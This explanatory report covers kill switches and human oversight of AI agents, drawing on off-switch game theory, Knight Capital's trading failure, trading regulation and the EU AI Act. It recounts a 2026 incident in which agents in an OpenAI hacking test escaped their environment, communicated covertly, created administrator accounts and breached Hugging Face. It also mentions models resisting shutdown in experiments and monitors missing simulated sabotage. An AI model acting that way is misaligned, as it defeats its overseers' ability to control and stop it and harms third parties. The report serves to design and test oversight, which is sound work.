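### What a switch is worth

A short formula shows how much this dependence matters. Suppose an agent is about to act. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *s* the chance that someone stops a harmful action in time. Let *G* be the gain from a good action and *f* the chance that someone wrongly stops one. Without a switch, the action is worth (1 − p)·G − p·L on average. A switch saves a share *s* of the losses and gives up a share *f* of the gains, so it adds:

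value of the switch = p·L·s − (1 − p)·G·f

If p = 0.2, L = 30 and f = 0, the switch is worth 0.2 × 30, or 6, with an overseer who stops every harmful action. It is worth about 0.8 with an overseer who stops only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands.

This is only an illustration, and a catch rate for routine prompts may differ in an emergency. People may do better when they can see money being lost. They may also do worse, because the testers had the dangerous command in front of them, while in an emergency nobody may be looking at the right screen.

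False stops reduce an overseer's value further. If a good action gains 10, the weaker overseer's value falls from 0.8 to zero once she also stops about one good action in ten. An overseer who caught every harmful action could make the same number of false stops and still have a value of 5.2.

### Why an agent might leave its switch alone

The formula assumes that the agent stops when told to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI system that could disable its own off switch would have a reason to leave it enabled.

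In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure how much she values a particular action. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is also worth zero.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 8 on average. The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving the switch alone, which is the expected loss the human prevents. Whenever the robot would otherwise act, its gain from waiting equals the value of the switch.

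Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this gain is never negative if the human is rational. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

The gain shrinks when the human makes mistakes. The researchers modelled a person who errs more often when less is at stake, and who allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)). A higher β means more errors. In the example above, this gives:

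| β | Chance she stops a harmful action | Chance she stops a good one | Robot's gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 95% | 27% | 3.6 |
| 40 | 68% | 44% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 57% | 48% | −0.4 |

In the last row, the robot would serve her better by ignoring her. For example, the researchers say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

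They also derived a general result for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how closely the human's permission follows the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. A robot that is very sure of its guess (small σ²) and faces an erratic human has little reason to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants. But designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that unsure of her wishes wouldn't be much use.

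The wholesaler's clerk makes a different kind of mistake from the person in this model. She approves nearly everything, so she rarely stops any action, good or bad. A robot would still gain a little by waiting for her and would have no reason to bypass her, but she would give the company little protection. An overseer who keeps halting good work would give the robot much less reason to wait than she does.

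The original game also gives the human all the information the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the human knows whether she runs the older or the newer of two operating systems, and only the assistant knows which of them the code suits. If the assistant always waits for her decision, the average payoff is 1. If it runs code for the older system without asking and waits only when it has code for the newer one, because that code could crash her computer, the average rises to 1.75. Always waiting does worse even though the human is perfectly rational, because she can't see what the assistant sees. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information made the assistant defer to her less.

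Both models cover a single decision in which asking the human has no downside and she can take as long as she likes. They also describe what an ideal agent would have reason to do, and the agent a company has bought may not do the same. The company still needs a switch that the agent can't reach, and someone who will use it quickly.

### Where the time goes

The time between an agent's first harmful action and the end of the harm has four parts:

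- **Detection** lasts until a person or a monitor notices the problem.
- **Decision** lasts until someone orders a stop.
- **Access** is the time it takes to reach the control, for example by finding whoever has the password.
- **Effect** is the time between using the control and the harm ending.

A vendor who advertises an instant kill switch is describing only the last of these.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent sends a fraudster $9,000 every two minutes. The night technician notices after 20 minutes, spends 15 wondering whether to wake the finance director, needs 5 to find the password, and waits 2 for the bank to cancel the login. In those 42 minutes the company loses $189,000 in 21 payments. A standing instruction to stop the agent first and call the director afterwards could prevent seven of those payments, compared with one for a faster switch.

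### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. It lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of trading. These facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order settling its case against the firm.

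A few days earlier, a technician had copied new code to seven of the system's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held an old routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server ran the old routine. The routine no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders, and the system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

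From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in a holding account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell the source of the buildup and had to decide what to do without knowing what was wrong.

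Knight had no procedure for such incidents and had given its technologists no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. New orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew.

They could have stopped the system without diagnosing the fault. At $10 million a minute, halting a healthy system for ten minutes would almost certainly have been cheaper than letting a faulty one run for a single minute. Their instinct to find the fault first is understandable, though, because disconnecting the system would also have held up legitimate customer orders.

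An automatic limit could have stopped the trading without waiting for them to decide. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had not connected the holding account's limit to the order system. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, more than 3,000 times that limit. If the positions built up evenly, an automatic stop set at ten times the limit would have triggered within about ten seconds.

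Knight had also had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not ask more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

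### How OpenAI noticed and halted its agents

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 unfolded over weeks, which gave people many more chances to stop it. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, inside a closed environment at OpenAI. The table below lists most of the dates given in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
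| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal software server, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
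| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders began stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocked new runs of the test and found evidence linking its agents to the attack |

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. In a letter, members of Congress complained that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

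OpenAI's monitoring missed the break-in itself for about a week, but the company had detected related behaviour earlier. On 27 June the responders traced the scanning to agents in the hacking test and found that the agents were passing messages through the software server. The responders knew this two weeks before the break-in and advised against stopping. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know how significant the message board was. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI later accepted that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

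On 19 July, the first stops came five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud store, took full control of a server and created an administrator account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

Stopping the agents also took much longer than giving the order. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. The company had no tool in July that could halt tests across the whole organisation by model or type of test, and is now building one.

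### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a new procedure for monitoring agents. Automated monitors examine agents' actions and written reasoning, and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated checks. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless these teams can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

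Staff now need a reason to continue a test, rather than a reason to stop it. On 27 June, before this change, they didn't think they had a reason to stop. The change is an improvement because people are usually uncertain during an incident, and uncertainty now leads to a pause.

If the rule had applied on 19 July, the deadline would have fallen at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets but almost a week too late for Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. They would very probably have helped, since no such monitors were running on these tests. But OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so its estimate may be too favourable.

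The alert of 27 June is a harder test for the new rule. It was accurate, because the agents were scanning the network, but agents in a hacking test are expected to hack. Tired responders could call such an alert a false positive when they mean only that it has an innocent explanation. The rule should make responders answer a stricter question, such as whether the agents stayed inside the environment they were given. OpenAI is writing definitions of which behaviours require escalation, and clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

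If OpenAI meets both targets, as much as an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the decision to pause. That may be quick enough for an intrusion like the one in July, when more than 11 hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's internal credentials and the agents' first commands on its servers. But it could be too slow for a failure like Knight's, which lost the company $460 million in less than an hour, or for the wholesaler's agent, which can empty an account in seconds.

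The procedure also relies on a person to pause the run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says it requires an immediate pause once the half hour is up, but the run continues if nobody answers the page. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that would end a test automatically when nobody responds, and it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no human involved. On 2 September it told two House Democrats that its engineers were building such automatic shutdowns, according to The Next Web (2026).

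OpenAI's developer page *Misalignment monitoring* says the company can already halt a customer's conversation with some models automatically when its monitoring finds a potential problem. But the monitoring runs alongside the agent and doesn't check each action first, so a payment could go out before the conversation stops. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

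These measures take a lot of computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its security, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

### Default to stop

A default to stop is a rule that halts or blocks an action unless a person actively decides to let it proceed. If nobody reads an alarm, the action stops, which may delay some work that was fine, whereas a default to continue would let any harm go on.

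Suppose half of the actions that set off an alarm are harmful, a harmful one loses 30 and a good one gains 10. The overseer judges correctly whenever she looks. The formula then gives these average values for the switch, per alarm:

| Share of alarms she looks at | Default to continue | Default to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| None | 0 | 10 |

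An overseer who never looks costs the company everything under the first rule and a third of the value under the second.

When nobody reviews an alarm, stopping the action by default is better only if p·L is greater than (1 − p)·G, which means *p* must be above G / (G + L). With these numbers the threshold is 25%. Half of the actions behind these alarms are harmful, so it makes sense to stop them. If only one in five were harmful, stopping them all would prevent average losses of 6 per action but give up average gains of 8.

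The threshold for stopping is much lower when a stop does little damage and the harm it could prevent is large. If a bad payment loses $10,000 and holding a good one for a day costs $50 in staff time and apologies, the wholesaler should hold any payment with more than about a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent. A hospital's agent may need a higher threshold, because holding back a test result might itself harm the patient.

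False alarms are the main drawback of the rule. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a month, of which ten go badly wrong. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Even a monitor this accurate produces about 100 false alarms a month, along with nine real ones. If each false alarm halts work for an hour, the company loses about 100 hours of work a month, and someone has to respond to many of the alarms at night. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that the cost of effective oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own.

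Stopping to ask about everything also makes each question less informative. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) compares an agent that asks only about risky proposals with one that also asks about safe ones, using a mathematical model in which asking and reviewing both carry a penalty. When the agent asks about both kinds, the human can't tell from the question whether a proposal is risky. Even a reviewer who never gets tired then either approves them all, which wastes the effort of asking, or shuts down good proposals along with bad ones.

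Real reviewers also learn from experience that most alarms are false. Like the clerk with her flagged payments, staff at the imaginary company can dismiss every alarm and usually be right, in their case about 92% of the time. After a few months, they may press "false alarm" by reflex, as they once pressed "approve". The rule would still stop the agent by default, but a person would override it every time, and each override would look like a careful decision in the records. OpenAI's procedure has this weakness, because the run continues if someone confidently dismisses the alarm within the half hour.

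If the imaginary company cut its false flags to one in ten thousand sessions without missing more real problems, nearly half of its alarms would be real, and its staff would have good reason to take each one seriously. But engineers often reduce false alarms by making a monitor less sensitive, which lowers *s* as well as *f*. They should check that the trade-off is worth it, because having fewer alarms will feel like progress even if the monitor is missing too many real problems.

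The company can also ask for a specific written reason before anyone dismisses an alarm, as it might before a high-risk approval, and repeat the alarm if the behaviour continues. Who decides also matters, because OpenAI's researchers understand their experiments best but also lose the most when one stops. As with the wholesaler's switch, it makes sense to let one team pause a run alone but require the security team's agreement before the run resumes.

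The same default should apply to restarting. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised server offline, removed the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, before it understood how the agents had been communicating, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

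## How a kill switch is tested

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed one version of the models it was trying to shut down and found it only six days later. A company that tests its kill switch when nothing is wrong can find a missed version before it does any harm.

### What a test has to show

If an administrator clicks "disable" and the agent's status turns grey, she has learned only that the button changes the status. A proper test has to establish that:

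- the command reaches every running copy of the agent, and any jobs or other agents it has started
- the harm ends within a stated time
- nothing starts again on its own
- the systems that depend on the agent reach a safe state
- the people on duty know when to use the switch, and how.

A tester can't easily prove that every copy of an agent has stopped, because she can only inspect the copies she knows about. She will learn more by checking the systems the agent acts on. If the bank, the supplier database and the email server all reject requests made with the agent's logins, a copy that is still running can do much less damage.

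Someone has to write down the time limit before the test, because afterwards almost any result can seem acceptable. Testers also have to keep watching after the agent stops, because it may restart hours later when a server reboots or a scheduled job runs.

### Component tests and drills

A component test checks one control by itself. For example, the wholesaler could cancel a spare bank login every night and confirm that the bank refuses it. Component tests are simple enough to automate, but passing them can make a full stop seem more reliable than it is. If a full stop needs five controls and each works 95% of the time, all five will work only about 77% of the time, assuming that they fail independently. A component test also can't reveal a missing control, such as one for a service that nobody put on the company's list.

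In a full drill, staff carry out the whole stop, from the alarm to paying urgent invoices by hand, at a time they all know in advance. The drill might reveal that the technician who can cancel the bank login has no access to the job scheduler. But because the drill is announced, she will have the password ready and the finance director will be awake. It would test very little of how staff notice a problem and decide to act, which took 35 of the 42 minutes in the wholesaler's emergency.

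An unannounced drill tests whether the technician notices the alarm at two in the morning and acts on it, much as planted requests test a reviewer's attention. These drills are disruptive, so a company will hold few of them, and a few passes prove little. A night shift that would fail three drills in ten still has about a 24% chance of passing four in a row. Each drill also tests only one scenario and only the people on duty at the time.

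Frequent surprise drills may lead staff to mistake a real alarm for another exercise. The company should tell them to treat every alarm as real until the organiser calls it off.

### Kill functionality in European trading law

The closest legal precedent comes from algorithmic trading, in which software decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order to buy or sell. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms that trade this way to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market where they have placed them. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It needs this information to cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the others in place.

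*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer to a question put to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, lets the firm combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them immediately. The wholesaler could adopt the same standard. It will probably never have one button that covers the bank, the job scheduler and a second agent, but its technician could make one decision and then work through a written list.

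Firms must test their systems and controls, including the kill functionality, under heavy load every year. The tests use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Heavy trading might leave a cancel command waiting behind thousands of orders, even if the command works when trading is light. Knight Capital's monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy. Firms must also have a policy on when to use the kill functionality, and must test their wider arrangements for disruptions every year.

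The firm uses the results in a yearly self-assessment. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any faults it finds. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) asks firms to state whether they comply with each article of the regulation. The briefing also treats a firm as trading by algorithm if its software sets the details of its orders, even if a person authorises every order, so human approval does not exempt the firm from having a kill switch.

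British guidance is more specific about testing the switch itself. The PRA (2018), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, expects firms to have both manual and automatic kill switches and to check periodically that they work and how fast. Together, the EU regulation and the PRA's guidance cover each part of the test in some form.

| What a test must show | What the trading rules ask for |
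|---|---|
| Every copy stops | The firm can trace each order to the algorithm, trader, desk or client behind it |
| It stops in time | Monitoring raises an alert within five seconds, cancellation is immediate, and the firm measures the kill switch's speed |
| Nothing restarts | Trading resumes only when a person restarts it, and the procedure names who may do so |
| Dependent systems are safe | A shutdown does not disrupt the market, and the firm has another way to manage its open orders and positions |
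| People are ready | Staff have training and a usage policy, and the firm tests whether people with enough authority can reach each other out of hours |

The contact test is easy to copy and probably worth the small effort. The wholesaler can call its finance director at two in the morning to see whether they answer.

The EU requires firms to keep their stress tests away from live systems. This is sensible, because a test that disrupted a stock exchange would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. But a switch that has worked on a copy may still fail on the real system. The PRA expects firms to record any important differences between the two, and to use testers who did not write the code. If the wholesaler's test copy has no nightly job, the wholesaler should record that, because a successful test on that copy doesn't show whether the job would stop.

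### The American market access rule

The US rule on brokers' access to markets, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look like mistakes or duplicates, but it doesn't mention a kill switch (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these limits, with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks, which it may assign to a customer that is also a registered broker.

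Like the wholesaler's automatic rules, these limits work even if nobody is watching, but they catch only problems that someone has expressed as a number.

At least once a year, the broker must review how well its controls work and document the review. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. This gives the chief executive a reason to ask hard questions before signing, but it can't make a faulty control work, and Knight Capital lost its $460 million when the rule was already in force.

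### What supervisors have found

Regulators' reports suggest that trading firms are better at installing controls than at proving that the controls work. Britain's markets regulator, the FCA, examined ten firms' self-assessments and supporting documents for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten firms had adequate controls for checking orders before sending them, and the self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review. But some firms had skipped parts of the regulation, such as its requirements on IT outsourcing, and some tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions.

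The FCA obtained formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved, according to its reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Its published findings do not cover whether the firms' kill switches worked.

American supervisors have found similar gaps. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports that some firms had not documented their yearly reviews or listed the systems and controls they had examined. Others relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. The guide recommends checking that "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, trigger when an order crosses the limit.

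Emergency controls such as kill switches have also failed in practice, according to *Algorithmic trading* (2021), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, though the report does not describe the cases. At most of the trading firms the AFM examined, compliance staff could use the kill switch themselves or were in contact with someone who could. The AFM added that having a kill switch is not enough to satisfy the rule that requires this contact.

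A firm's controls can fail before anyone uses a kill switch. In Britain, the FCA fined Citigroup's London trading business £27.8 million after a large batch of share orders reached the market by mistake. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a separate fine of £33.9 million, partly for breaking its rule on algorithmic trading. No hard block rejected the whole batch. The trader dismissed a pop-up warning, and the system did not require scrolling down to read all its alerts first. The firm's monitoring was then too slow to escalate internal alerts about the trades. A drill that tested only the cancel command would have missed all of these faults.

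### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

Cancelling orders is much narrower than halting an agent. An unexecuted order is on a known market, under the firm's name, and the market has a standard way to cancel it. At the wholesaler, the closest equivalent is the batch of payments waiting at the bank for release at six. Cancelling those payments would be a good start, but the agent could send another two minutes later.

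Some trading rules cover more than cancelling orders. The PRA's definition of a kill switch includes stopping trading or blocking a user's access, and Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, proposed in 2025 to require switches that immediately suspend a misbehaving trading algorithm. A suspended trading algorithm leaves behind mainly orders and positions, which the firm can list, but an agent may leave a half-edited database, a scheduled job or a second agent. The wholesaler therefore also has to test whether its record of these is complete.

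An agent may also interfere with an attempt to stop it, as AI models have done in some experiments, so a test must not rely on the agent's cooperation. If the agent stops because someone asked it to, the test shows only that it complied that time. The wholesaler needs to know that payments will end even if the agent keeps trying to make them.

### What AI developers have tested

The developers' tests Axios describes mostly concern detection. Anthropic has focused more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. In tests it reported for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

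It caught the other 12 in some trials and missed them in others. A company that ran the test only once might have recorded some of those 12 as caught and thought itself safe from them. A kill switch that works only when the network is quiet could likewise pass a single test, which is a good reason to repeat even the tests a switch has passed.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system. It found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which now have fixes. An outside attacker is a useful addition to any test plan because a system's builders tend to test for the problems they had in mind when they built it.

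These results don't show how long Anthropic would take to stop every copy of an agent after an alarm. OpenAI could test its 30-minute rule for suspicious runs by staging an alert at night. If developers published the results of such drills, including how many copies were running and when the last one stopped, outsiders could judge whether such rules worked in practice.

### A test plan for the wholesaler

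The wholesaler can work out its time limit from the loss it is willing to bear. In the earlier example, the agent sent a fraudster $9,000 every two minutes. If the company decides it could survive losing $45,000, it can afford five payments, which gives it ten minutes from the first one. The bank takes two minutes to cancel a login, so the technician has eight minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and find the password. Those steps took her 40 minutes before. She will almost certainly need an automatic alarm, and permission to act before she calls the finance director.

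Someone from outside the team that runs the agent should plan the drill. She creates a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the wholesaler and sets every test payment at one dollar. She pauses the real agent and replaces it with a simple script that uses the same logins, requests a payment every two minutes, and ignores any message to stop. The drill runs on the live system and begins at 2:00 a.m., when no real payments are due for several hours.

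| What the test must show | What the tester does | The company passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy stops | Starts a second script and schedules a job for 2:30, without telling the technician | The bank, the supplier database and the email server accept nothing from any of them after 2:10 |
| It stops in time | Runs the payment script from 2:00 | No more than five payments leave, and none after 2:10 |
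| Nothing restarts | Reboots the server at 3:00 and tries the old logins again | Nothing runs before noon, and a restart then needs two named people |
| Dependent systems are safe | Leaves three test payments at the bank for release at 6:00 | The bank releases none of them, the supplier file is correct, and a clerk pays one urgent invoice by hand by 9:30 |
| People are ready | Gives the technician no warning | She stops the script without waiting for permission, and then calls the finance director |

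The tester should also log in as the agent and try to remove the technician from the list of people who can stop the agent. The attempt has to fail. Bahidika lists changes to an agent's own oversight settings among the actions no agent should take by itself.

During the drill, the technician may not ask the agent's vendor for help. In its briefing, ESMA expects a trading firm to be able to suspend its algorithms without a supplier's consent or intervention, and the wholesaler should likewise be able to suspend its agent when the vendor's help desk is closed. The wholesaler has to rely on the bank, so the two should agree beforehand on how the drill will work.

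A record of one drill might look like this:

| Time | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The first test payment left | The bank's log |
| 2:03 | The alarm reached the technician | The phone company's record |
| 2:06 | She decided to stop the agent | Her entry in the incident log |
| 2:09 | The bank cancelled the login | The bank's log |
| 2:10 | The bank refused the sixth payment | The bank's log |
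| 2:30 | The scheduled job changed an account number | The database's log |

The company only just met its time limit, since five payments had left by 2:08. But it failed the drill because the scheduled job used a separate database login that was not on the technician's list. In a real fraud, that job could have put the criminal's account number back into the supplier file after everyone thought the fraud had been stopped. The company should add the login to the list, repeat the drill within a month, and keep the failed result on record beside the new one.

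An outsider can check much of this record because the bank and the phone company produced part of the evidence. The tester should give the plan and the pass criteria to an auditor before the drill, so that nobody can relax them afterwards. The record should list everything that was running. Some of the brokers in FINRA's findings lacked such a list for their own reviews. The record should also state how the drill differed from a real emergency, such as the tiny payments, the quiet hour and the use of a script. The PRA can ask to see a trading firm's kill-switch documents. If the wholesaler has no such supervisor, its auditor or insurer could ask to see the wholesaler's documents instead.

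A yearly drill may be too infrequent for software that changes every few weeks. ESMA's briefing advises firms to consider testing again after they change the kill switch's logic, replace an outside supplier or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. The wholesaler could run its component tests every night and repeat the full drill whenever it gives the agent a new model, tool or login. A new login is the most important of these because that is how the scheduled job escaped.

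## What laws and official frameworks require

The wholesaler's drill is voluntary, as is Singapore's framework, which recommends remedies for automation bias such as written reasons for approvals. European Union law addresses automation bias and requires a stop button, but companies don't have to comply until December 2027. In the United States, a bill would require the largest AI developers to keep a kill switch. The US government forced the withdrawal of two models in June 2026 without any such law.

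### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, concern "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it at work. For the wholesaler's agent, the software vendor is the provider and the wholesaler is the deployer.

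*Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The provider must also supply the system to the deployer in a form that lets its overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

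| What the overseer must be able to do | At the wholesaler, if its agent were high-risk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The clerk knows which invoices the agent tends to get wrong and can see what it is doing |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to approve whatever the agent proposes |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can tell where a new account number came from |
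| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can reject a payment, or pay an invoice by hand |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt the agent without leaving the supplier file half edited |

The Act describes automation bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. Knowing about this tendency is a weaker safeguard than checking the output. Skitka's students, for example, kept following wrong instructions after a lesson about such errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a mathematical study of penalties and human oversight, cites a lapse in clinical decision-making as one that Article 14 "anticipates and cannot prevent".

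The overseer must also be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", the last ability in the table. Article 14 defines this stop less exactly than the European trading rules define theirs. It sets no time limit and doesn't specify whether the stop must reach work that the system has already handed to someone else. If 30 fraudulent payments are waiting at the bank for release at six, the wholesaler could argue that its agent hasn't halted in a safe state, and the vendor could reply that the bank isn't part of its system.

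None of these duties falls on the clerk. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. The deployer must also suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. So the vendor must provide most of the capability to stop the agent, and the wholesaler must give staff the authority to use it and make sure the agent is suspended when the law requires it. The wholesaler still has to decide which employee will do this at two in the morning.

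### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If either reviewer fails to respond, the default is to take no action.

A second reviewer is more useful if the two work separately. A second crew member made no reliable difference in Skitka's simulator, where the pairs worked together. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. Then 16% get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 40% do if the second reviewer simply follows the first. Separate reviewers may still make the same mistakes, since both start from the match the system proposed.

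The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, and a false match in their work can have serious consequences, so the exception could exclude many of the cases where the rule matters most.

### A deadline that moved six days before it arrived

High-risk systems on the Act's main list, Annex III, were due to comply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reported that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. A provider that follows them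 will be legally presumed to have complied. The standards could also settle arguments like the one about the 30 payments.

Some older systems may escape the duties for longer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say the Act covers systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If regulators treat a new model as a significant change, an agent that gets one every few months would probably lose this exemption quickly.

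Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning their understanding of how to use AI. At the wholesaler, this could include teaching the clerk about automation bias, but the duty doesn't require the wholesaler to give her a stop button.

### Whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk

Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, but most of the Act's duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so an agent built only to pay invoices would fall outside Article 14, even though it can empty a company's bank account.

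Most agents on sale can do many things, and the same one might pay invoices and rank job applicants. Whether an agent is classified as high-risk depends on its *intended purpose*, which the provider sets out in its instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft, if those materials present a system as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

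Article 14 would probably apply to the agent the wholesaler uses only to pay invoices if the vendor advertised it for "any office task", but it wouldn't apply if the vendor sold the same agent strictly for invoices, even though the risk to the wholesaler's money is identical. The Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so it is more likely to cover an agent that might treat a job applicant unfairly than one that might pay a fraudster.

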